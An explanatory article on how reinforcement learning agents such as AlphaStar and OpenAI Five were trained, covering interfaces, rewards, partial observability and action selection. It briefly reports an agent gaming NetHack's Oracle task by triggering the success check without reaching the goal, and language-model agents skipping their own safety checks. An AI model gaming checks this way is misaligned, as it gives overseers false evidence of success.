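# Reinforcement learning in StarCraft and Dota 2 compared with open-ended real-world action spaces

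## What a reinforcement learning agent needs from its environment

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a game, a simulated machine or a real machine. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent to choose actions that earn more reward. In 2019, two agents trained largely in this way reached the top level of human play in video games that have full-time professional players. DeepMind's AlphaStar did so in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five did so in Dota 2.

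Judged by the number of choices alone, StarCraft II is a surprising place for reinforcement learning to succeed. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, count about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step of the game. NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game that runs in a text terminal, takes one keystroke at a time, so it offers about as many choices as a keyboard has keys. Yet learning methods often failed at one NetHack task, finding a character called the Oracle somewhere on levels 4 to 9 of the dungeon, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

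The NetHack Learning Environment puts the original game, rules unchanged, behind a standard RL interface, as *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) describes, so a missing connection between program and game cannot be the explanation. Agents built on large language models have since got much further. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) shows Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 dying with a score of 576 at an early checkpoint and reaching 25,822 at a later one, although later agents still sometimes died by skipping one of their own safety checks. But those agents start with extensive knowledge about the world. For an agent that has to learn everything by trying, the number of available actions is a poor guide to how hard a task will be, and it helps to look at a task small enough to write out in full.

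### A task with two actions

In the cart-pole task, a hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The version described in *Cart Pole*, a page in the manual of Gymnasium, a widely used library of RL environments, has two actions, pushing the cart left (0) or right (1). The force is always the same, so the agent can neither push gently nor wait. At each step the agent receives an observation of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

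Every step earns a reward of +1, and an attempt, or episode, lasts at most 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500. The episode ends early if the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the centre of the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track.

The agent's program needs only two commands to practise. "Reset" starts a new episode, with each of the four numbers at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and returns the first observation. "Step" takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and a signal that shows whether the episode is over. Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* distinguishes an episode that has "terminated", because the pole fell or the cart ran off, from one that the environment "truncated" at the 500-step time limit, which does not count as a failure.

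An agent learning to balance a pole is not told how to do it. Its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, may begin with random pushes, so the pole soon falls over. The agent has to learn from differences in how long its attempts last.

### The loop in symbols

At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r_t$ and the next observation $o_{t+1}$, and this repeats until the episode ends at some step $T$. The history $h_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$ contains everything the agent has observed and done so far. The policy $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the probability of choosing $a_t$ given that history. In the game agents the policy is a neural network with many millions of adjustable weights, denoted $\theta$.

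The aim, in the form that Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives it, is the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

"Expected" here means averaged over all sources of randomness: the starting position, any chance events in the environment, and the actions the agent samples from its policy.

Many methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ a little below 1. In Murphy's example, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 reduces a reward of 1 that comes 15 steps later to 0.86. Discounting can help in cart-pole under Gymnasium's alternative scoring, which gives 0 for each ordinary step and −1 for the step on which the pole falls. Without a discount, every attempt that ends in a fall totals −1, whether it lasted 10 steps or 400, so the total doesn't distinguish good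 attempts from bad ones. Discounting brings the total closer to 0 the later the pole falls.

Over a long game, though, the same discount makes the final result almost irrelevant to early decisions. At 0.99 per step, a win 20,000 steps away is worth less than $10^{-87}$ of its full value at the start. Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar without a discount, scoring a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

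To use the formula, someone must already have defined what counts as an observation, an action and a reward, and the agent must be able to repeat the loop often enough for an average to be meaningful. The formula does not include the number of available actions.

### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a real-time war game with an economy. In the usual competitive form, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings and call for different strategies. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on buildings, research and an army. The army may grow to hundreds of units, and the player gives orders to all of them. A player who loses every building loses the game. Games last from a few minutes to an hour (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). AlphaStar's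 games took about ten minutes and thousands of actions.

Players normally see only the parts of the map where they have units, and they see those parts in detail only through a camera that they have to move. A player has to send a unit to find out what the opponent is building.

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls a single character, called a "hero", with its own abilities. Weak computer-controlled soldiers, called "creeps", march continually from each base towards the other. Players earn gold by killing creeps and spend it on items that make their heroes stronger. A structure called the ancient stands deep in each base, and the game ends when one team destroys the other's.

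A Dota 2 team sees only the ground near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this comes to about 20,000 steps per game, compared with about 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go.

### Hidden information and late rewards

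In cart-pole, the four numbers the agent observes and its next push determine where the cart and pole will be a moment later, so the agent doesn't need to remember the past. In StarCraft and Dota 2 it does, because the current observation leaves out most of what the opponent is doing. This is called partial observability. Murphy gives the example of a maze where the same view of a door may appear in several places that each call for a different move, so the agent can tell them apart only by remembering how it got there.

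The StarCraft and Dota 2 agents both used a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next and learns during training what to keep in it. An enemy army that walked out of sight a minute ago can therefore still affect what the agent does now. In principle, an agent could instead keep a probability for every possible hidden state of the world and update all of them after each observation, but this calculation is infeasible for games this large.

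Learning is also harder when an action's consequences are delayed. A StarCraft II player decides early on which units to build and may not learn whether that was wise until the armies meet. If the only reward is the final result, the agent receives a single number for thousands of actions, both good and bad. Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play* that this signal becomes less reliable with every step between the action and the reward, and that the statistical remedy, taking many more samples, requires a lot of computation.

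Another remedy is to reward things that usually lead to winning. Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to win, but they also added reward signals for events such as the death of a character or the collection of resources, and found these signals important for successful training. They wrote this reward function at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game. This approach works where people know what progress looks like and the program can measure it.

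### How the agent improves

AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both learned with policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely if the results were better than expected and less likely if they were worse. Suppose a cart-pole agent is in a position from which the pole stays up for another 100 steps on average. It pushes left, and the pole stays up for 140. Training then raises the probability of pushing left in similar positions. If the pole had fallen after 60 steps, training would have lowered that probability.

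OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of its introductory course on RL, derives the rule behind this. With $J(\theta)$ for the expected total reward, the direction in which to change the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$ is the change in the weights that would make the chosen action more likely. The advantage, $A_t$, sets the size of that change and whether to apply it or reverse it. One estimate of the advantage is the total reward from step $t$ onwards minus the total the agent could have expected at that point, which gives +40 in the first cart-pole case and −40 in the other. This estimate excludes rewards from before step $t$ because the action cannot have caused them. The expected total usually comes from a second learned function, the critic,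 which is trained alongside the policy.

The rule for updating the policy does not include the environment's dynamics. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what follows them. The environment's probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so their terms are zero in the derivative of the log probability. An agent can therefore learn StarCraft II without anyone having written the game's dynamics as equations, as long as it can play and receive the results. However, the gradient is an average over episodes that the agent has to play. A few episodes give a very noisy estimate, and each update changes the policy slightly, so the agent has to keep playing to collect new data.

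The rule also reinforces whatever earns reward, even if the designers didn't intend it. *AI Finds A Way* describes an agent that collected the reward for NetHack's Oracle task without finding the Oracle. The program tested for success by checking for the Oracle's symbol, which appeared beside the agent's character because the character was hallucinating.

The rule can only reinforce actions that the agent has tried. The agent therefore has to experiment to discover better actions, but it benefits from what it has learned only if it also takes the actions that have worked best so far. Plaat compares this to finding the way to the supermarket in a new neighbourhood, where the first route that works may not be the shortest but looking for another takes time. One simple compromise is to take the best known action 90 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise.

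Random actions are enough to get started in cart-pole, where every additional step brings a reward, but they are nearly useless for discovering a new strategy in StarCraft II. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it will do worse than before, so training discourages aircraft, even though skilful use of them might win more games. Discovering that skilful use by chance would take a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Under the 90-to-10 compromise, the probability of taking twenty random actions in a row is $10^{-20}$, and the probability that they are the right twenty is lower still. AlphaStar's designers shortened the search by using records of human games, but to improve on those games an agent still has to try many things that will probably turn out badly.

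### What a game supplies

Researchers took up video games partly because a game brings together several things that this kind of learning depends on. Vinyals and colleagues listed some of them in 2017, when they released the software that connects StarCraft II to learning programs. The list is not a recipe for success: NetHack offers all of them too, and the standard RL agents of 2017 made no significant progress on the full game of StarCraft II, although they reached about a novice's level in small practice scenarios. The five that matter most for a comparison with work outside games are these:

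- **A fixed interface.** Observations arrive, and actions go out, in a format that the agent's designers know in advance.
- **A fast simulator.** The game is itself a program, so many copies can run at once, and each can start again on command.
- **A clear score.** The program determines who has won, without a human judge.
- **Stable rules.** What an action does in one game it also does in the next, at least until the publisher changes the game.
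- **Harmless failure.** A lost game costs computing time and nothing else.

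## How StarCraft II and Dota 2 are connected to a learning program

Valve made Dota 2 and Blizzard made StarCraft II for people who look at a screen and use a mouse and keyboard. Neither game came with "reset" and "step" commands, so someone had to build the fixed interface through which the agents learned. *AlphaStar* (Choi, 2020), a master's thesis by a member of the AlphaStar team, defines a game interface as the protocol through which an agent receives observations and sends actions. For an old Atari game, the protocol can be short. The agent receives a grid of 210 by 160 coloured pixels and sends back one of 18 numbers. Dota 2 and StarCraft II needed much longer protocols, whose designers had to make many decisions about what the agent would see and do.

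### One step of Dota 2

Dota 2 already had an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that other programs can use to read the state of the game and give orders to a character. Valve provides it for people who want to write bots, or computer-controlled players, in Lua, a small programming language. The API gives no information about parts of the map that the bot's team can't see, so OpenAI could not accidentally show its agent something that a human player would not know.

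A Lua script inside the game can't train a large neural network, which runs on other machines. Berner and colleagues therefore loaded a helper program into the running game through a debugger, a tool that programmers normally use to inspect a program while it runs. The helper contained a gRPC server. A server is a program that waits for requests and answers them, and gRPC is a standard way for one program to call a function in another, even on a different computer. OpenAI's server offered functions for setting up a game and for advancing it by one step. A step goes like this:

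1. The Dota 2 engine, the part of the game that works out what happens next, runs OpenAI's Lua code. The Lua code sends the current state of the game to the gRPC server and waits for an action.
2. The learning program calls "step" with the action it has chosen. The call travels over the network to the gRPC server, which passes the action to the Lua code.
3. The Lua code gives the order, and the engine moves the game forward.
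4. The Lua code sends the new state to the server, and the server returns it to the learning program as the next observation.

The game and the learning program both "block", meaning that each waits for the other's output before continuing, so the game pauses if an action is late. People play Dota 2 in real time, but this arrangement made it closer to a turn-based game. OpenAI ran its training games at about half normal speed because it could then run slightly more than twice as many at once.

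OpenAI let the game engine run on to the next observation while the network was still processing the last one, because pausing the game for every calculation would have wasted computing time. Each action therefore took effect one step late. Because of this delay, and because the agent acted only on every fourth frame, it took between 167 and 267 milliseconds to react to something new. People take about 250 milliseconds in laboratory tests, and probably longer during a Dota game. The interface also let the agent choose which of the next four frames to act on, but the agent never learned to use this option well, and always acting on the first frame worked better.

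OpenAI packed Dota 2 and its server into a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Any computer with Docker can start identical, isolated copies from such an image, so the researchers could run many games on each machine and set up or reset any of them remotely. Collecting the game's state piece by piece in Lua was slow, so the final system used a faster function, added in cooperation with Valve, that gathers everything at once.

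### What OpenAI Five observes

At each step, OpenAI Five receives about 16,000 values, each with a fixed meaning, rather than a picture of the game. More than half of them describe units. The interface has room for 189 units, including heroes, creeps and buildings, and gives 43 numbers for each, such as its position, the direction it faces, its attack damage and its health over the last 16 steps. Zeros fill any unused places. If there are too many units of one kind, the agent observes only those closest to its team's heroes.

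Berner and colleagues left out the pixels because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame of every training game would have taken many times as much computation.

The list also includes information the agent would otherwise have to work out or remember. One entry gives the time until an enemy projectile arrives. Another gives the number of creeps attacking a unit at close range, which the API doesn't report, so OpenAI's code estimates it from what is visible. When an enemy hero walks out of sight, the interface keeps providing what the agent last saw of it. The agent also gets one value for whether Roshan, a powerful monster that either team can kill, is definitely alive and another for whether it is definitely dead. Having two values lets the interface show when a team is unsure, which is important information for the agent.

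In symbols, the path from game to action has two parts:

$$s \xrightarrow{\;E\;} o \xrightarrow{\;\pi\;} a$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, and the encoder $E$ turns it into the observation that the policy $\pi$ receives. Training changes only $\pi$. People wrote $E$, and if they left something out, the agent could at best infer it from the rest of the observation.

The agent also gets all its values at once, whereas a human player has to click around the map and open menus to find the same information. Berner and colleagues acknowledge this difference but don't think it significantly distorts the comparison.

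### Decisions that OpenAI left to scripts

The interface also determines which decisions the agent makes. A human Dota player buys items, chooses which of the hero's abilities to improve, and picks six items to keep ready for use. The player also directs a courier, a creature that can't fight but carries purchases from the shop. In OpenAI Five, hand-written scripts made all these decisions. They improved each hero's abilities in a fixed order, bought items from a fixed list, kept roughly the most valuable items ready, and steered the courier.

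During training, OpenAI randomly varied the order in which heroes learned abilities and the lists of items they bought, so that the agent would also face opponents who had chosen differently. It based the items it inserted on what people usually buy for each hero, which was the system's only use of data from human games.

Berner and colleagues say that most of the scripts exist for historical reasons. They first gave the agent a few kinds of action and added others over time. Each addition could eventually make the agent stronger, but it took engineering work and sometimes disrupted training. For example, the network might quickly learn never to use a new action, and so never find the few situations where it helps.

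Buyback returns a dead hero to the game early in exchange for gold. When OpenAI first moved this decision from a script to the network, the network handled it worse than the script had. Because the agent played against itself, both teams in its training games now kept misusing buyback, and it adapted its whole strategy to this. OpenAI solved the problem by enabling the new action in a few training games at first and gradually increasing the share. The other scripts were still in place when the agent reached superhuman level, and by then OpenAI saw no reason to remove them.

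OpenAI also limited its agent to 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes. It removed a few items and power-ups that let a player control several units at once, because supporting them would have complicated the interface.

The small selection of heroes also made it much easier to choose a team. Before a normal game, the teams take turns choosing heroes. OpenAI Five had no training in this, but it could estimate its chance of winning from the first few frames of a game. OpenAI calculated that estimate in advance for all 4,900,896 ways to form two teams from 17 heroes, and a conventional search program used the results to pick. With 117 heroes there would be about $2 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, far too many to evaluate this way.

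The agent might have been able to learn more heroes. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues found that early training with 80 heroes was only about 20 per cent slower than with 17, though they didn't test whether the slowdown grows later in training. The effect of the scripts is harder to judge, because Berner and colleagues never trained the agent without them, though they believe it would have played even better that way.

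### StarCraft II: clicking on a screen or choosing from a list

Researchers who worked on the original StarCraft had to rely on an interface that enthusiasts built by reverse engineering (Liu, 2021, *Rethinking of AlphaStar*). For StarCraft II, Blizzard wrote an official API that lets a program start a game, get observations, give orders and go through recorded games. Blizzard also released a Linux version that runs without drawing the graphics, which makes training much faster. DeepMind then added PySC2, a layer of Python code that turns Blizzard's API into the loop of observations and actions that RL programs use.

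The first version of PySC2, which Vinyals and colleagues described in 2017, imitated the controls that people use. The agent received a stack of grids, each showing a single property, such as the type, owner or health of the units at each point. One set of grids covered the whole map coarsely, and a second set showed the area under the camera in detail. The agent then chose from about 300 functions. To move a soldier, a person presses M and clicks on a destination, and PySC2 combined these steps into one function that takes the destination as an argument. The agent still had to select the soldier first by clicking on it or drawing a rectangle around it, which meant moving the camera if the soldier was off the screen.

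Vinyals and colleagues gave several reasons for this design. It made human games easier to learn from, and it avoided the unrealistic number of actions that ordering each unit separately would take. Blizzard had also designed the game around these controls, so having to divide one's attention is part of what makes it interesting.

AlphaStar used the "raw" interface, in which the game supplies a list of units with their properties and the agent gives an order by picking entries from the list. Each unit has a long identification number in the game, but AlphaStar only had to output the unit's position in the list, such as "2", and the interface looked up the number.

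Liu compared screen clicks with the raw interface on a small task, building up an economy at the start of a game. Placing one building with screen clicks takes three actions (move the camera, select a worker, place the building), and Liu counts about $3.5 \times 10^{16}$ possible sequences. The raw interface requires only one action, chosen from about 17 million. When Liu trained agents on this task, the one using the raw interface improved, while the one using screen clicks made no visible progress.

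For the whole game, the number of choices at each step rose from about $10^8$ in the 2017 interface to $10^{26}$ in AlphaStar's, because one raw action can apply to any group of units. AlphaStar still succeeded at the full game, where the 2017 agents had failed. The interface doesn't fully explain this, because AlphaStar also had a better network, a far larger training programme and initial training on human games. But Liu is right that DeepMind had made the problem easier than the one it presented in 2017 and said little about this at first. PySC2 didn't offer raw actions to other researchers until September 2019.

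### The argument over the January 2019 matches

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, each by 5–0. Only MaNa was playing the race he specialises in. DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, and people soon argued about whether the matches had been fair.

AlphaStar used the raw interface without a camera, so it could observe every visible unit on the map at once. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the matches, nevertheless attributes the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking, quicker reactions or the interface. It reports that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and had an average reaction time of 350 milliseconds. DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera, and it was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal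 rating.

Many players were not convinced. A columnist for The Escapist, an online magazine, objected to DeepMind's claim that the matches were played "without any game restrictions" and argued that the terms had overwhelmingly favoured the AI. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high partly because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than those of either player.

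Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at what the players were doing during their fastest moments. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute (APM) over five seconds and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving new orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when it was directing units individually and every action mattered.

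Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players usually peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and he found no clear case above about 450. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had a five-second peak of nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had probably made a substantial difference, although he thought this was harder to prove than many of DeepMind's critics did. A few seconds of fighting can decide a game, so his figures are a good reason not to rely on DeepMind's averages.

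The camera's effect is harder to assess. When DeepMind announced the results, MaNa played a live game against the version with a camera and won by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its units. That version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him. Korzekwa suspected that the short training and the extra work of controlling a camera both contributed to the loss, but one game isn't enough to tell how much each mattered.

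### A camera, a speed limit and a delay

DeepMind changed the interface before AlphaStar played on Blizzard's public server later in 2019. The changes, which TLO had helped design, included a camera view and stricter limits on the agent's speed, according to DeepMind's second post, *AlphaStar* (October 2019).

The camera covers a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units, while even a small map measures 64 by 64. For enemy units outside the rectangle, AlphaStar receives only the owner, the position and a "display type", which marks, for example, a building that was visible earlier but isn't now. It can't take certain actions there, such as constructing buildings, and moving the camera uses up an action. But it can select its own units anywhere on the map, so Liu calls the camera "fake". In the paper on the final version, Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that people can do this only by assigning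 units to groups beforehand, which is less flexible. They add that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit the advantage, because it had learned its habits from human games.

A separate layer of software between the agent and the game limits the agent to 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute. This limit is looser than it sounds because one AlphaStar action can include selecting units, giving them a command and setting a target, which the game's own counter may record as three actions. On that counter, AlphaStar averaged 200 to 259 actions a minute, depending on its race, and its human opponents averaged 234 to 317.

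AlphaStar's delays have two causes. It takes about 110 milliseconds for an observation to reach the agent and for the resulting action to reach the game. With each action, AlphaStar also chooses how long to wait before its next observation. This wait averages 370 milliseconds but can last several seconds, and AlphaStar reacts late if the opponent does something surprising in the meantime.

In smaller training runs, Vinyals and colleagues found that speed limits either lower or higher than AlphaStar's made the agent weaker. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent their training perfecting the control of units in battle and learned fewer strategies. The limit, which DeepMind had introduced for fairness, may therefore have helped AlphaStar to learn.

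TLO, a co-author of the paper, wrote that the new version felt "very fair". It no longer detected everything when he attacked in several places at once, and although its control was excellent, he thought a human could in theory match it.

Liu was less satisfied. Liu looked at the games the final version played as Protoss and counted only effective actions, which exclude those that change nothing, such as repeated clicks on the same unit. AlphaStar made 182 effective actions per minute against its opponents' 154, although it made fewer actions per minute overall. Human players spent half of their actions on moving the camera, while AlphaStar spent only about a third, so it had 58 per cent more effective actions per minute for everything else. It also had no mouse to move and never selected the wrong unit in a crowd.

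DeepMind removed the most obvious advantages, but no setting would make the match exactly equal. Vinyals and colleagues say that there is no generally accepted idea of fairness in such games. In the same paper, they criticise OpenAI Five for its scripts, its small number of heroes and its lack of a camera.

### Designing an interface takes knowledge of the game

In studying how agents learn, how much the designers had to know about the game matters more than fairness to human players. The designers chose the camera size, reaction time and number of actions per second, and they needed to understand StarCraft II well to choose sensible values. DeepMind consulted professional players and Blizzard's staff about these settings.

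Choi points out that such settings can change what kind of problem a game is. Chess without a time limit becomes mostly a matter of searching through as many moves as possible. If each player has only a microsecond, there is hardly any time to plan, and the game becomes a contest in writing efficient code. Choi also warns that observations prepared by experts can improve an agent's play but tie the method to one game, making it much harder to use where nobody has prepared anything similar. Choi therefore wants an interface to be human-like, detailed enough to capture the game's complexity, and suitable for a neural network to learn from.

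These aims can conflict. The screen-clicking version of PySC2 was closer to how people play, but agents learned little from it. The raw interface was easier to learn from because it had already separated and labelled the units, so agents didn't have to learn to do this themselves. AlphaStar's designers also gave it the kinds of order each type of unit can carry out. According to Liu, PySC2 doesn't provide this information, so someone had to enter it by hand.

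Vinyals and colleagues argue that AlphaStar's way of choosing actions would work in any domain with a similar API, where there is a set of functions and each argument has a defined type. That is plausible, but it assumes that someone can list the functions. Blizzard had in effect done so when it designed StarCraft II, since every unit has a fixed set of commands and every command has a known kind of target.

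Even in a game, designers may not choose the right observations for an agent the first time. OpenAI modified its Dota 2 agent more than twenty times during ten months of training, mostly to change what the agent could observe. One modification added three numbers for the time until certain creatures and bonuses would next appear on the map, which Dota players know is important.

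## How an agent chooses among millions of possible actions

A cart-pole agent's network needs two outputs, one for each direction it can push, and an Atari agent's network can use 18, one for each action. StarCraft II has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at a single step, too many to give each its own output, since AlphaStar's entire network has only 139 million weights. AlphaStar and OpenAI Five therefore build each action from several parts, such as what to do, which units should do it and where. Researchers calculate the number of possible actions by multiplying the number of options for each part, so published figures vary a lot depending on which parts they counted.

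### Where the counts come from

Vinyals and colleagues put the number of possible actions in the 2017 screen-clicking interface at about $10^8$, depending on screen resolution. Selecting units by drawing a rectangle can account for most of these. The agent has to choose two corners and decide whether to add the units to those already selected. That makes $2 \times 4{,}096^2$, or about 34 million, possible actions on a grid of 64 by 64 points, and about 100 million on a grid of 84 by 84. An order to move needs only one point, so it has a few thousand variants.

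AlphaStar's number is much larger mainly because it can order any group of units, and a player with 50 units has $2^{50}$ possible groups, or about $10^{15}$. AlphaStar also chooses among several hundred types of action and, for many of them, a target on a grid of 256 by 256 points. With 300 types, this gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ combinations, not counting the choice of when to act next. Each additional unit doubles the total, so $10^{26}$ is only a rough figure for a game in progress.

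For Dota 2, OpenAI gave a figure of 170,000 actions per hero in June 2018, many of them invalid at any given moment. Leaving aside the choice of an exact spot on the ground, about 1,000 were valid on average. The final agent of 2019 had up to 30 "primary actions", such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. It could combine them with 4 delays, 189 units and 81 positions around a unit:

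$$30 \times 4 \times 189 \times 81 = 1{,}837{,}080$$

This is a ceiling, which the agent would reach only if all 30 primary actions were available and every one of them needed a unit and a position. Most need less:

| Example | What the agent chooses | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Use an item that has no target | delay | 4 |
| Move | delay, position | 324 |
| Attack | delay, unit | 756 |
| Cast a spell at a spot near a unit | delay, unit, position | 61,236 |

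Berner and colleagues also counted the actions actually available in two games against OG, the reigning world champions. The agent had an average of 8.1 primary actions available at each step. Including their targets and delays, this came to between 8,000 and 80,000 actions, depending on the hero. The range is wide because some heroes have more spells and items of the kind in the table's last row.

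The Dota 2 figures are for one hero, while AlphaStar commands a whole army, so the $10^{21}$-fold gap between the figures overstates the difference between the games. OpenAI Five consists of five copies of the same network, each controlling one hero. If each hero has 80,000 options, the team has about $3 \times 10^{24}$ combinations. In both games, many options also have practically the same effect, such as sending a soldier to one grid point or to the one beside it.

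### Casting one spell in Dota 2

OpenAI Five chooses each part of an action with a separate action head, a small set of outputs at the end of the network. The 81 positions form a square of 9 by 9, so one head can choose the column and another the row. The heads then need only

$$30 + 4 + 189 + 9 + 9 = 241$$

outputs to cover all 1,837,080 combinations.

Suppose the agent controls Sniper, a hero with a spell called Shrapnel that makes projectiles rain down on an area. An enemy hero is running away, and the best place for the spell is a little way ahead of it. The network gets there as follows:

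1. It condenses the observation into one long vector (a list of numbers) and feeds this into its memory. It also keeps a separate, shorter vector for each of the 189 places in the list of units.
2. Filters that OpenAI wrote by hand remove primary actions that are impossible at the moment, for instance because a spell is still recharging or has no valid target nearby. Suppose eight remain.
3. The network gives each of the eight a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one action at random according to them. It draws Shrapnel.
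4. It does the same for the units, and draws the fleeing enemy.
5. Two more heads choose a column and a row, each from −4 to +4, counted from the enemy's position. They give +2 and 0, which is a spot two grid steps ahead of it.
6. The last head chooses the delay, from 0 to 3 frames.
7. The interface combines these choices into one order and gives it to the game.

The scores in the third and fourth steps come from an attention mechanism. The network produces a vector $q$ from its memory, which describes roughly what it is looking for, and compares it with a vector $k_i$ for each option. The more closely the two match, the larger their product $q \cdot k_i$, and the more probable the option:

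$$p_i = \frac{m_i\, e^{q \cdot k_i}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{q \cdot k_j}}$$

The factor $m_i$ is the action mask, which is 1 for an option the agent may choose and 0 for one it may not, so forbidden options get a probability of exactly zero and the probabilities of the allowed options sum to 1. PySC2 supports the same method in StarCraft II by including a list of the currently available functions in each observation. An agent can't order a move, for example, before it has selected a unit.

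OpenAI's mask for the units is less strict. Each primary action has its own learned numbers between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the units' vectors by them before making the comparison. Properties that matter for Shrapnel can then count for more than they would for a healing spell. The agent can still pick an invalid target, in which case the hero does nothing for that step.

OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the June 2018 network shows eight heads, and the one that selects the target unit receives no information about which action the agent has chosen. In OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the next version, from August, the selection of the unit depends on the chosen action.

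### What separate heads learn together

Dividing an action into parts also changes how the agent learns. The probability of the complete action is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log \pi(a \mid h) = \log p_{\text{action}} + \log p_{\text{unit}} + \log p_{\text{column}} + \log p_{\text{row}} + \log p_{\text{delay}}$$

The policy gradient rule uses this logarithm, so it adjusts each head separately but uses the same advantage for all of them. If casting Shrapnel turns out well, the agent becomes more likely to cast it, to aim at that enemy and to use that delay, even if the delay made no difference. These errors should average out over many games. But separate heads also let the agent reuse what it learns across actions. Once it has learned with one spell that badly wounded heroes make good targets, it doesn't have to learn this again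 for every other spell.

Sharing an output head between actions can also do harm, as Berner and colleagues found with teleporting. Most targeted actions are for fighting, while teleports, which move a hero to a different part of the map, are much rarer. With a single head for both, what the agent learned from fights would have overwhelmed what it learned from teleports. OpenAI therefore gave teleports their own head for choosing a unit. It also used three separate heads for choosing a position, including one for placing wards, which reveal the area around them. This raises the number of outputs to 466, still far fewer than the 1.8 million possible actions. When an action doesn't use a head, training ignores that head's output because adjusting it would only add noise.

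Another weakness is that the column and row heads draw independently. A hero might be able to escape to the upper left or the lower right, while enemies wait in the other two corners. If each head gives equal probability to its two good values, half of the draws will send the hero into a corner with enemies. The agent can avoid this by always using the same escape route, but then an opponent can predict the route.

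### AlphaStar makes its choices in order

AlphaStar avoids this problem by choosing the parts one after another and feeding each choice into the next. A policy of this kind is called autoregressive. Leaving out two small yes-or-no decisions (whether to put the order in a queue and whether to repeat it), its probability for an action $a$ after history $h$ is

$$\begin{aligned}\pi(a \mid h) = {} & \pi(\text{type} \mid h) \times \pi(\text{delay} \mid h, \text{type}) \\ & \times \pi(\text{units} \mid h, \text{type}, \text{delay}) \\ & \times \pi(\text{target} \mid h, \text{type}, \text{delay}, \text{units})\end{aligned}$$

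If the action type is "construct a building", the next output heads can select a worker and then free ground near that worker. If it is "attack", they can select soldiers and then an enemy within the soldiers' range.

Choosing each part of an action based on the parts already chosen follows the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution, so in principle the agent can represent any probability distribution over its $10^{26}$ actions. Independent heads are the special case in which earlier choices don't affect later ones. However, the network has to compute its heads in sequence. Language models use the same rule to write text one piece at a time, and DeepMind (2019) expected AlphaStar's design to be useful for translation and language modelling.

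The delay matters more here than in Dota 2. Silver and Vinyals, two of AlphaStar's developers, explained in an online question session that the agent first learns from human games how long to wait, and that reinforcement learning then adjusts the delay. Suppose an agent without this option must save money for an expensive building and has to decide at every step whether to wait. Even if it waits with a probability of 99 per cent each time, it has only a 13 per cent chance of lasting 200 steps, or nine seconds. With a delay, it can wait for several seconds with a single decision.

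### Selecting a group of units

The hardest part of the formula is the choice of units, because the number of units changes and an ordinary head has a fixed number of outputs. AlphaStar uses a pointer network, whose outputs are positions in its own input. It scores the units in the list with the kind of attention described above, so it can handle any list up to the interface's limit of 512 entries.

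One such choice gives one unit. To select a group, the network repeats the process:

1. It scores all the available units, along with an extra option that means "stop".
2. It draws one of them.
3. If it has drawn a unit, it adds that unit to the group, removes it from the options and updates its memory with what it has chosen so far.
4. It repeats this until it draws "stop".

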